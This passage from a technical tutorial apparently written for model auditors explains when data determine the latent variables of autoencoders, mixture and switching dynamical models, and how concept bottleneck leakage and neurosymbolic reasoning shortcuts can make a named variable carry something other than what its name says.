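An auditor can't tell from the eigenvalues alone how the length of a latent state will change. A different affine map turns the same *A* into a matrix with rows (0.9, 4) and (0, 0.5), which has the same eigenvalues. The state (0, 1) now moves to (4, 0.5), then (5.6, 0.25), and its length reaches about 6 at the third step before it starts to shrink. The length of a latent vector is therefore a poor measure of how far a system has moved, and the auditor should decode the states and measure the change in the observations.

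Nonlinear relabellings can change the eigenvalues too. Leaving out noise, let *z*ₜ = 0.9*z*ₜ₋₁ and define *w* = *z*³. Then *w*ₜ = 0.729*w*ₜ₋₁, and the halving time drops from 6.6 steps to 2.2. Both versions produce the same observations if the second decoder begins by taking a cube root. But if the transition has Gaussian noise and the designer requires Gaussian noise in every version, this relabelling isn't allowed, because the cube of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian. The positive results all depend on restrictions like this one.

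### Mixture priors with piecewise affine decoders

Kivva and colleagues assume that the prior is a Gaussian mixture with any number of components and that the decoder is piecewise affine. ReLU networks are piecewise affine because they divide the latent space into regions and apply a single affine map in each. The observation is the decoder's output plus noise with a known distribution.

If two such models give the data the same distribution, their decoder outputs must also have the same distribution, because we know the noise distribution and can remove its effect. In a small enough region where both decoders are one-to-one, each is affine, so an affine map converts one model's prior into the other's there. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so their values in any small region fix their values everywhere, and the same affine map converts the whole of one prior into the other.

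| Further assumption | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| The decoder is one-to-one for some region of outputs, and almost no output comes from infinitely many latent points | The prior, up to an affine map |
| The decoder is also continuous and one-to-one everywhere | The decoder too, up to an affine map |
| The latent numbers are independent within each cluster, and for some pair of clusters the ratio of variances is different for every latent number | The prior, up to the order, scale and zero point of the latent numbers |

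The condition on variance ratios rules out the rotation. Suppose one cluster has variances (1, 1) and another has (4, 9). A 45-degree rotation leaves the first cluster as it was but gives the second a variance of 6.5 in both directions and a covariance of size 2.5. The latent numbers are then dependent within that cluster, which violates the model's independence assumption. If the second cluster had variances (4, 4), every rotation would still be possible.

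The paper also shows that without the condition in the table's first row, two priors can produce the same data even though no affine map converts one into the other. For example, if the decoder outputs |*z*|, clusters of equal spread at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same data as clusters at −2, 1 and 3. The first two clusters are 1 apart in one model and 3 apart in the other.

The ordinary variational autoencoder is the case with a single cluster. If its ReLU decoder is continuous and one-to-one, the data determine the latent variables up to rotation and reflection.

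These theorems assume infinite data, a correctly specified model and the best possible likelihood. Training uses finite data and the ELBO, so Kivva and colleagues also checked how well separate training runs agree. They trained a related mixture model ten times on handwritten digits. The average correlation between runs was about 0.7 when they matched latent coordinates one to one, and between 0.91 and 0.94 after a linear alignment, which suggests that most of the disagreement was affine.

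### Switching models

Researchers who use a switching model to identify a mouse's actions in video need to know whether other actions and dynamics could also explain the same video. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) treats such a model as a mixture with one component for each possible sequence of regimes. With *K* regimes and *T* time steps, there are *K*ᵀ components, so three regimes and ten steps give 59,049.

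One result covers models that switch between regimes and have Gaussian transitions whose means and covariances are analytic functions of the previous state. Linear functions and softplus networks qualify, but ReLU networks don't. No two regimes may have the same transition or the same starting distribution. The decoder must be piecewise affine and almost always one-to-one, and the noise must have a known distribution. The data then determine the latent dynamics up to an affine map and the numbering of the regimes. If the regimes follow a stationary Markov chain, the data also determine the probabilities of moving from one regime to another.

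That table is the most readable part of Johnson and colleagues' mouse model, but the theorem doesn't cover the model as they built it. The theorem assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the latent state, but their decoder computes the noise variance from that state.

Even when a model is identifiable, training may not find the right answer. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li generated data from three regimes and two latent dimensions, and measured how well the regimes were inferred with the F1 score, which equals 1 for perfect labelling. With 2 to 100 observed numbers per time step, the F1 score was at least 0.996 and the error in the transition means was at most 0.031. With small colour videos, the F1 score was still 0.988 and the model reconstructed the videos almost perfectly, but the error in the transition means rose to 0.309. The researchers attribute this larger error to the reconstruction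 term of the ELBO, which outweighs the term that trains the dynamics when there are many pixels.

In these models, the next regime depends only on earlier regimes. A ball that bounces off a wall changes direction because of where it is, so its model needs an arrow from the continuous state to the next regime. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves identifiability for models with this arrow. It also allows any decoder that is an invertible function of the latent state and noise, but restricts the dynamics in return.

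The data determine the latent states up to an affine map if the regimes' noise levels and mean functions meet certain conditions and two further requirements hold. First, in some part of the latent space, every regime must be more likely to continue than to switch. Second, for each regime there must be a sequence of states that makes that regime more probable than all the others combined. With three regimes that are equally probable at first and each continue with probability 0.9, a single step is enough if its probability density is more than 2.33 times as high under the right regime as under any other. Regimes that resemble each other more closely need longer sequences.

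The ambiguity narrows to order and scale only if, for any two latent numbers, the ratio of their noise levels differs between some pair of regimes. This condition is easier to satisfy than that of Kivva and colleagues, which requires a single pair of clusters to distinguish all the latent numbers.

The 2026 paper tests the approach on 10,000 videos of a bouncing ball, where the four regimes are the ball's four diagonal directions of motion. It trains its own model on the exact likelihood instead of the ELBO.

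| Model | Regime F1, 64 observed frames | Regime F1, next 36 frames | Image error over 500 predicted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact likelihood, regime depends on state | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.027 |
| Exact likelihood, regime independent of state | 0.867 | 0.362 | 0.092 |
| The 2023 model | 0.819 | 0.345 | 0.106 |
| SNLDS, an autoencoder whose regime depends on state | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.059 |
| Variational recurrent network | No regimes | No regimes | 0.028 |

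The arrow from state to regime made the largest difference. Without it, even models trained with exact likelihood predicted future regimes poorly. The variational recurrent network predicted images almost as well as the best model, although its latent dynamics aren't identifiable. An auditor therefore can't infer from accurate long-range predictions that the data determine the latent variables.

### When the assumptions hold only approximately

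Many of these proofs assume that observations are independent given the latent variables. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, use chest X-rays to show how this assumption can fail. In their example, the latent variable is the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in also affects many parts of the image, and may depend on the disease. Those parts therefore remain dependent on each other even when the disease state is known.

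Li and colleagues prove that if the violation is small enough, the data still determine the latent variables up to an invertible map. For larger violations, they derive an upper limit on the error that is proportional to the violation. The theorems show that a slightly wrong graph doesn't necessarily prevent the data from determining the latent variables. But they can't certify a particular model, because both results depend on how the observations are distributed given the true latent variables, which an auditor doesn't know. The invertible-map guarantee is also the weakest grade, and it doesn't ensure that the eigenvalues are preserved.

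Another common assumption concerns the prior. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) study identifiability when the distribution of the latent variables *z* can take almost any form and has to be learned. Their data are *p* yes-or-no observations, such as answers on a test. The probability of each yes is a fixed increasing function of β + αᵀ*z*, with separate α and β for every question.

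Exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. After any sufficiently small change to α and β, some other latent distribution compensates perfectly. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments doesn't prevent this. But the possible discrepancy shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows:

$$\text{discrepancy} \;\le\; C\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$$

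If *C* were 1 and *c* were 0.1, the limit would be 0.59 for 10 questions, 0.12 for 100 and 0.008 for 1,000. The theorem doesn't give the actual constants, so an auditor can't calculate the ambiguity for a particular questionnaire. The discrepancy also doesn't count rotations, which remain possible. The result covers a simple response formula, not a deep decoder, but it still suggests that a flexible prior is less worrying when each latent vector affects many observed variables.

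### Checking a fitted model against a theorem

Papers often cite an identifiability theorem for a family of models and then fit a model outside that family. *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories* (Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues, 2026) documents this mismatch in its own model, which sorts patients into classes. Each class has an average path through the latent space, each patient deviates from their class's path, and a decoder converts latent states to medical measurements.

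If the decoder and noise levels are known, the paper proves that the data determine the class proportions and paths up to the numbering of the classes, under several conditions. In practice the model has to learn the decoder, and for that case the paper sketches an argument based on the theorem of Kivva and colleagues. An auditor can compare its conditions with the fitted model:

| Condition | Fitted model | Met? |
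|---|---|---|
| Piecewise affine decoder | ELU units, which are curved for negative inputs | No |
| Noise with a known distribution | Training sets the noise variance of each measurement | No |
| One-to-one decoder | In the simulation, layer widths go from 3 to 128, 256 and 50; the usual proof requires widths that never decrease | Not established |
| Different variance ratios, for identifiability up to order and scale | All classes share the same latent covariance, so every ratio is 1 | No |

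To see whether this matters in practice, Letzelter and colleagues refitted the model to simulated patients with three other kinds of decoder unit, two of them piecewise affine, using five seeds for each version. When visits were missing completely at random, agreement with the true classes was between 0.90 and 0.92 for all four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grouping averages 0. After affine alignment, the correlation with the true latent states was between 0.84 and 0.87.

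The choice of unit therefore made no visible difference on these data. But the versions differed only in their units and, in some runs, their class proportions, so even the piecewise affine ones used learned noise and a narrowing last layer. No version met all the conditions, so the comparison can't show what meeting them would achieve.

The data may still determine the latent variables when a condition fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the proof for a known decoder requires classes of different sizes, but in an experiment on people walking with different leg braces, the model recovered most of the grouping even though the three classes were the same size.

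The auditor can also use the form of the ambiguity to decide which results to interpret. An affine map of the latent space would change the coefficients of the class paths but not the class proportions, the grouping of patients or the decoded paths. A class's decoded path, expressed in measured quantities such as heart rate, is therefore safer to interpret than its latent coefficients.

### Posterior collapse

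In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the data provide no information about a latent variable, so its posterior equals its prior for every observation. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that this happens exactly when the fitted likelihood p(*x* | *z*) is the same for every value of *z*. This follows because the posterior is proportional to p(*z*)p(*x* | *z*), which is proportional to p(*z*) only if p(*x* | *z*) doesn't vary with *z*.

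They call such a latent variable non-identifiable, a narrower use of the term than the one above. In the rotation example, different latent values produce different images in both models, so neither has collapsed, yet the data can't be used to tell the models apart.

Collapse can occur even with exact inference. Suppose the data come from two well-separated clusters, and we fit a two-cluster latent mixture with a completely flexible decoder. One solution reproduces the true clusters. In another, both latent clusters are the same standard normal distribution, and the decoder alone produces the two groups. Both solutions have the same likelihood, but in the second, every observation has a 50% probability of belonging to each cluster.

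A piecewise affine, one-to-one decoder rules out an exact tie, because no affine map turns one normal distribution into two separate clusters. But a large network can come very close to a tie, and the difference may not be detectable in a finite data set. An auditor should therefore measure collapse even when an identifiability theorem applies.

Wang and colleagues use three measures:

- The average divergence between the recognition network's output and the prior, which is the penalty in the ELBO. It is zero after a complete collapse.
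- The share of active units. A latent number counts as active if its inferred mean varies across observations with a variance of at least 0.01.
- The mutual information between observation and latent variable, estimated from the recognition network.

The average divergence alone can be misleading, because it equals the mutual information plus the mismatch between the pooled latent values and the prior. In the table below, one model of Yelp reviews has a divergence of 10.0 but an estimated mutual information of only 0.1.

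All three measures depend on the recognition network, which can collapse even if the model's own posterior hasn't. To check whether only the recognition network has collapsed, the auditor can change *z* while holding the decoder's other inputs fixed. If the decoder's output distribution changes but the recognition network outputs the same distribution over *z* for every observation, the fault is in the recognition network.

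Some remedies change the training. A β-VAE with β = 0.2 multiplies the divergence penalty by 0.2, and a lagging VAE gives the recognition network extra training. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting parameters may no longer approximate the maximum-likelihood solution. They instead change the decoder, using gradients of convex functions so that different latent values always produce different distributions. In one dimension, the slope of a strictly convex function always increases, so it never takes the same value twice, and a similar property holds in higher dimensions.

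| Model | Fashion images: active share | Fashion images: mutual information | Fashion images: test log-likelihood | Yelp: active share | Yelp: divergence | Yelp: mutual information | Yelp: test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 0.1 | 0.9 | −258.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −635.9 |
| Lagging VAE | 0.4 | 1.6 | −248.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −631.0 |
| β-VAE | 0.6 | 2.4 | −245.3 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.1 | −637.3 |
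| One-to-one decoder | 1.0 | 2.6 | −242.3 | 0.7 | 9.1 | 0.9 | −634.2 |

The one-to-one decoder kept the most information on both data sets and also fitted the images best. On Yelp, the lagging VAE had the best likelihood while its latent variable carried almost no information, so choosing a model by likelihood would have favored a nearly collapsed one. The one-to-one decoder is slower to train because it requires gradients of gradients. It also doesn't remove the rotation ambiguity or prevent near-collapse, since different latent values may produce distributions that differ only slightly.

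### Comparing training runs

An auditor can combine the theorems with a practical test:

1. List the assumptions of the closest theorem and check each one against the code and the data. Note the ambiguity that the theorem would leave.
2. Retrain the model with several random seeds, and keep the runs that fit held-out data about equally well. A run with a clearly worse fit may differ only because its training went badly.
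3. Set aside latent numbers that have collapsed, because they contain only noise and no alignment can match them.
4. Align the latent values of each pair of runs, using the same observations for both. Fit the alignment on one part of the data and measure agreement on another.
5. Compare the quantities that people will actually interpret, such as eigenvalues, regime labels or decoded class paths.

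The method for aligning two runs should match the way they are expected to differ. To allow for differences in order and scale, the auditor pairs each latent number in one run with its most correlated partner in the other, using each partner only once. To allow for an affine map, the auditor uses linear regression to predict one run's latent values from the other's. If two runs differ by a 45-degree rotation of two independent latent numbers with equal variance, the best one-to-one correlations are only 0.71, but the regression predicts perfectly. If linear regression fails and a neural network succeeds in both directions, the runs contain the same information in coordinates related by a nonlinear map, and the auditor shouldn't compare their eigenvalues. If the neural network fails too, the runs may contain different information.

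The auditor should look at the agreement between every pair of runs, 45 pairs for ten runs, and not only at the average. The average can be good even when the runs form two groups that agree internally but not with each other.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs may share a bias unrelated to the data. For example, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues start training from the data's principal components, the directions in which the observations vary most. This makes training more stable but gives every seed a similar starting point. The recognition network can also bias the results toward particular axes, as in the rotation example. An auditor should therefore vary the starting method and the form of the recognition network along with the seed.

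Disagreement between runs is more conclusive, because two runs that fit equally well but have different eigenvalues after a fair comparison show that the available data and training procedure don't determine the eigenvalues. An auditor can also search for such a pair by adapting the method that Xia and colleagues use for causal effects. The auditor trains one copy of the model with an added reward for slower decay and another with a reward for faster decay, while requiring both to maintain the original fit to held-out data. If the halving time can be anywhere from 2 to 20 steps without a loss of fit, the auditor should report that range instead of the 6.6 steps from a single run.

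## Checking that a named variable carries what its name says

Agreement between training runs shows at most that a latent variable is stable, not what it represents. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the graph doesn't show what a variable represents either, using the pavement model as an example.

The model's calculations never use the names of its variables. If someone replaces "season", "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every probability stays the same. With different numbers, the same code could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world. Making that connection requires setting the names aside and working out what each node responds to, so a node called "rain" needs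 the same checking as a neuron in a neural network that someone suspects of detecting rain. Wentworth adds that the name can do harm, because readers may think they already know what the node means.

The first step is hard to dispute, and most of the replies to the post concern what follows from it. One commenter points to how people made each part. If designers build or train a part to do a job that people defined, its name describes that job, but if training optimizes the whole system at once, nothing holds the part to its name. Another mentions hand-built simulators, such as the Unity game engine and the epidemic model GLEAMviz, which are large but still readable because people wrote the parts. A third notes that a neural network would be readable too if someone chose the meaning of every neuron and set the weights accordingly, so the difficulty comes from learning and not from the type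 of model. One response accepts that such differences matter in degree but maintains that the central problem is the same for both kinds of model. (Whether any of this would work for models with billions of variables is a separate dispute.)

Given these replies, an auditor learns more by asking what ties each variable to its name than by asking whether the model has a graph. A working rain gauge ties the variable "rain" to actual rainfall. If the gauge breaks, only the prior, the graph and the moisture readings remain, and none of these identifies the variable as rain. Researchers have studied two stronger ties, though both can fail. In concept bottleneck models, people label the named variables in the training data. In neurosymbolic models, people hand-write the rule that uses the variables.

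### How extra information gets into a concept

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. One network looks at an image and outputs a number for each of several concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings. A second network uses only those numbers to predict a label, such as the species. The graph is a chain from image to concepts to label, with no arrow from image to label. A user who sees a wrong concept value can correct it, which should improve the prediction.

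The concept values are usually soft, meaning probabilities between 0 and 1. Because the graph has no arrow from the image to the label, the image can affect the label only through these numbers, but a number with many decimals can contain much more information than a yes-or-no answer. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every remaining image. They first trained the concept network without odd/even labels, then trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the two concept probabilities. The true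 concept values would allow at best 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

This is possible because the probability depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits. A 9 resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, so the network might output 0.02 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both values mean "not a 4", but the second network can tell them apart. In the experiment, the output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) repeated the parity task and reported 67.3% accuracy, which a variant meant to reduce leakage lowered only to 64.9%.

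The leak can be larger if the two networks train together, because the first can then learn to pass on any information that improves the second's predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave it concept labels for only the first two. Knowing only those two signs allows at most 75% accuracy, since the third sign decides the answer whenever the first two differ. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time, and each of its two concept values partly revealed the sign of the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't help, because the unit didn't consistently learn that concept.

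Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training on concept labels requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

Hard values, which are only 0 or 1, would have prevented the leak in the parity experiment, since a correct network would output two zeros for every image. But hard values can also predict a label for reasons unrelated to their names. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and defined each concept as being on one side of a plane. They then predicted whether images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an even digit:

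| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues count the hard-value results as leakage too. Those results don't count as leakage under the stricter definition that later researchers adopted, because the true sides of the planes are themselves informative about the digit. Under either definition, a user can't conclude from accurate predictions that the concepts are the ones an expert would use.

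### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on computer-generated shapes. The models differed only in how heavily training weighted the concepts, and both predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should change nothing. One model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that predictor. The less accurate model's label predictor had relied on details of the soft predicted values that the true values don't contain.

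Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept. Let *c*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the model's value and *y* the label. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and *H* for entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

This concepts-task leakage score is positive if the model's value reveals more about the label than the true value does. A similar interconcept leakage score measures how much more the model's concept values reveal about each other than the true ones do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead use all the concepts at once:

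$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

This is the information about the label that the model's values add for someone who already knows all the true ones.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose two concept values each contain a hidden random bit, and the label depends on whether the bits match. Neither value alone gives any information about the label, so both per-concept scores are zero, but together the values determine the label, so the joint measure is above zero. Now suppose the value for "black wings" also encodes the true length of the beak. Its per-concept score rises if beak length predicts the species, but the joint measure stays at zero because the true beak length is already among the known concepts. An auditor checking whether each variable matches its name needs the per-concept scores, and also the joint measure to catch information spread across several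 variables.

Both quantities are hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare how well they predict the label. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally moved in the right direction, but their stability depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Parisini and colleagues tested their scores against the loss of accuracy after concept corrections. Across eight data sets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older impurity score.

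A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four architectures on one random seed each:

| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

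The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept values contain little extra information, but they also don't explain the prediction. An auditor should therefore check which variables have arrows into the label before comparing leakage scores.

### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts has to be inaccurate. He therefore calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the model retains all the information about the label that the concepts lack. The second, localization, is that the information about each concept is in the part of the model that a user changes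 when correcting that concept.

His main example predicts 200 bird species from 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units. Training includes an extra loss that measures the label error when every concept is set to its true value. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. The five largest weights for each species in their label predictors were also mostly the same, with an average overlap of 4.31 out of 5. The overlap was 4.45 between two restricted models with different seeds, and it fell to 2.01 when the larger model was trained without the extra loss.

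These results are good evidence that a model can use its concepts sensibly despite leakage. But the 500 units create a path from the image to the label that bypasses every named variable, so the concepts explain only part of each prediction. An auditor can see this path in the graph. Leakage inside a soft value is harder to notice because the graph looks the same with or without it.

The two conditions also don't make corrections safe. Suppose a label always equals a single yes-or-no concept, the model gets the concept wrong on 5% of images, and an unnamed unit equals 1 on exactly those images. The label predictor can learn to reverse the concept whenever the unit is 1, which makes every prediction correct, and both conditions hold. But if a user corrects a wrong concept, the unit is still 1, so the predictor reverses the corrected value and gets the label wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga had acknowledged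 that the conditions alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the label predictor. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

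Verghese and colleagues also tested bird models with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in random order. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss improved the final prediction on average once every concept was correct. However, in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Adding a loss that penalizes such increases lowered this share to 51.4% and the average worst increase by 92.6%, to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy. The remaining increases were common but small. Since users will rarely check all 50 concepts, an auditor should test partial corrections, preferably in the order that users are likely to make them.

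### Reasoning shortcuts

Leakage adds information to a variable that otherwise matches its name. A variable can also have the wrong meaning altogether, even when a person has written the rule that uses it. In a neurosymbolic predictor, a neural network reads concepts *c* from an input *x*, and a fixed rule derives the label *y*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Only the second factor is a neural conditional. The training data usually contain inputs and labels but not concepts, so the concepts are latent.

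Suppose a network sees one image of a handwritten digit at a time and outputs a number from 0 to 9. A rule adds the outputs for two images, and training checks only the sum. Assume the network gives every image of the same digit the same output. If the training pairs are 0 + 1 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5, the network can identify 0 and 1 correctly or swap them. For 2 and 3, it can output any of the six ordered pairs that add up to 5, such as 4 and 1. So 2 × 6 = 12 assignments fit the data perfectly, but only one is the intended assignment.

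Adding the pair 1 + 2 = 3 leaves two assignments, the intended one and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 3 and 3 as 2. The second gets every training sum right but would calculate 1 + 3 as 2. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 rules it out, because 0 can no longer be read as 1. The rule was correct throughout. The extra pairs helped because they connected the digits in new ways, which more copies of the first two pairs would never have done.

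An assignment like the swapped one is a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In the first two sums, no digit appears in both, so the readings in one can change without affecting the other. Shortcuts can remain even when the sums connect all the digits. For example, if the label is the sum modulo 4 (the remainder after division by 4), adding 2 to every digit modulo 4 changes no label. Data may also determine the meanings of some names but not others. The benchmark in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but a network can still read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

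Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. It assumes that each input has a single correct set of concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let *g* be the true concepts, α a function that replaces them with the model's readings, and β the rule. The number of assignments that fit perfectly is the number of functions α for which

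$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The count depends on the rule, on which combinations occur in the data, on what else the training objective rewards, and on which functions α the network's architecture permits. The architecture can make a large difference. Take three bits whose label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that reads all three together can replace each of the eight combinations with any of the four that have the same label, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 perfect assignments, even with every combination in the data. If the same network reads each bit separately, only the intended assignment remains, because the only other one that keeps all the information flips all three bits, which changes the label.

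The experimental results match the count. Marconato and colleagues trained three types of predictor on the three-bit task and on digit addition with all possible pairs, and kept 30 runs of each that fitted almost perfectly. When one network read all the inputs together, every run on the bits and 83% to 100% of the runs on digit addition learned a shortcut. No run learned one when the network read each input separately. For digits, this is because a pair such as 7 + 7 = 14 then leaves only one possible reading of 7.

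### Shortcuts in less complete data

Separate reading is not enough when combinations are missing. In a second experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then exchange the meanings of even and odd digits, since 4 + 8 has the same sum as 3 + 9. The researchers tried three remedies. One labelled some of the digits, another required the model to reconstruct the images, and an entropy penalty encouraged the model to use all ten digits equally often. The table shows F1 scores on test data, where 100 is perfect:

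| Remedy | DeepProbLog: sums | DeepProbLog: digits | Semantic loss: sums | Semantic loss: digits | Logic tensor network: sums | Logic tensor network: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Digit labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
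| Labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the models predicted up to 99% of the sums correctly while getting almost every digit wrong. No single remedy was enough, and the best combination depended on the type of predictor. The model with the semantic loss has an extra neural layer that predicts the sum, which probably explains why its digits improved least.

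The problem also occurs with real photographs. Marconato and colleagues used images from a car's camera, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Trained only on the actions, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because many of the relevant ones were wrong.

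*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of this task to explain the consequences. The rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights always stops when it should, even if the training data include every combination of the two, because the rule treats them alike. The mistake does no harm as long as the rule and the conditions stay the same, but when the model stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the variable "pedestrian" is true would not prevent this, because the variable can be false when a pedestrian is present.

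Accuracy on the labels can't reveal such a shortcut. An auditor can detect it by tabulating the model's concept values against the true ones, which people have recorded for a modest set of images. The table should cover combinations of concepts that were rare or absent in training, where a shortcut is most likely to matter.

### What the remedies cost and leave open

Remedies for shortcuts differ in how many assignments they eliminate. The table starts from the two sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 2 + 3 = 5:

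| Addition to the two sums | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| One labelled image of a 0 | 6 |
| The products of the same two pairs | 4 |
| A requirement that different digits have different readings | 4 |
| One labelled image of a 0 and one of a 2 | 1 |
| The sums 1 + 2 = 3 and 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |

The most direct remedy is to label a few variables. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit to choose between assignments that the sums can't distinguish, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also uses prototypes. But the count holds only if the network assigns the same value to every image of a digit. A real network can memorize a few labelled images and keep a shortcut for the rest, and labels alone helped little in the experiment with 16 pairs.

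The same remedy works for variational autoencoders, including the model by Siddharth and colleagues that separates a digit's identity from its style. When an image has a label, training sets the identity variable to that label, so the decoder reconstructs the image from the correct identity and an inferred style. The recognition network also learns to predict the label. For unlabelled images, the identity remains latent. This ties the identity variable to its name, but the style variable can still carry anything else the decoder needs, possibly including the identity again. To check, an auditor can hold the style fixed, change the identity and see whether the decoder draws a different digit in the same handwriting.

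Discrete values restrict leakage because they have no extra decimals that could carry other information. They can lower accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. On one synthetic data set in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, accuracy was 99.5% with soft values and 48.6% with discrete ones. Discrete values also don't prevent shortcuts, since a digit is already discrete and the network can still output the wrong one.

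Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous values but penalize extra information. For a yes-or-no concept, they pull the unit's average output toward 3 for yes and −3 for no, and add noise with variance 1. The penalty is half the squared distance between the average and its target. Moving the average 0.5 above or below the target to encode something else would incur a penalty of 0.125. Because of the noise, that shift could carry at most 0.16 bits, by the capacity limit from the discussion of missing edges. Training can still produce leakage if the extra information improves label predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so an auditor should measure it. The method also needs a concept label for every training example.

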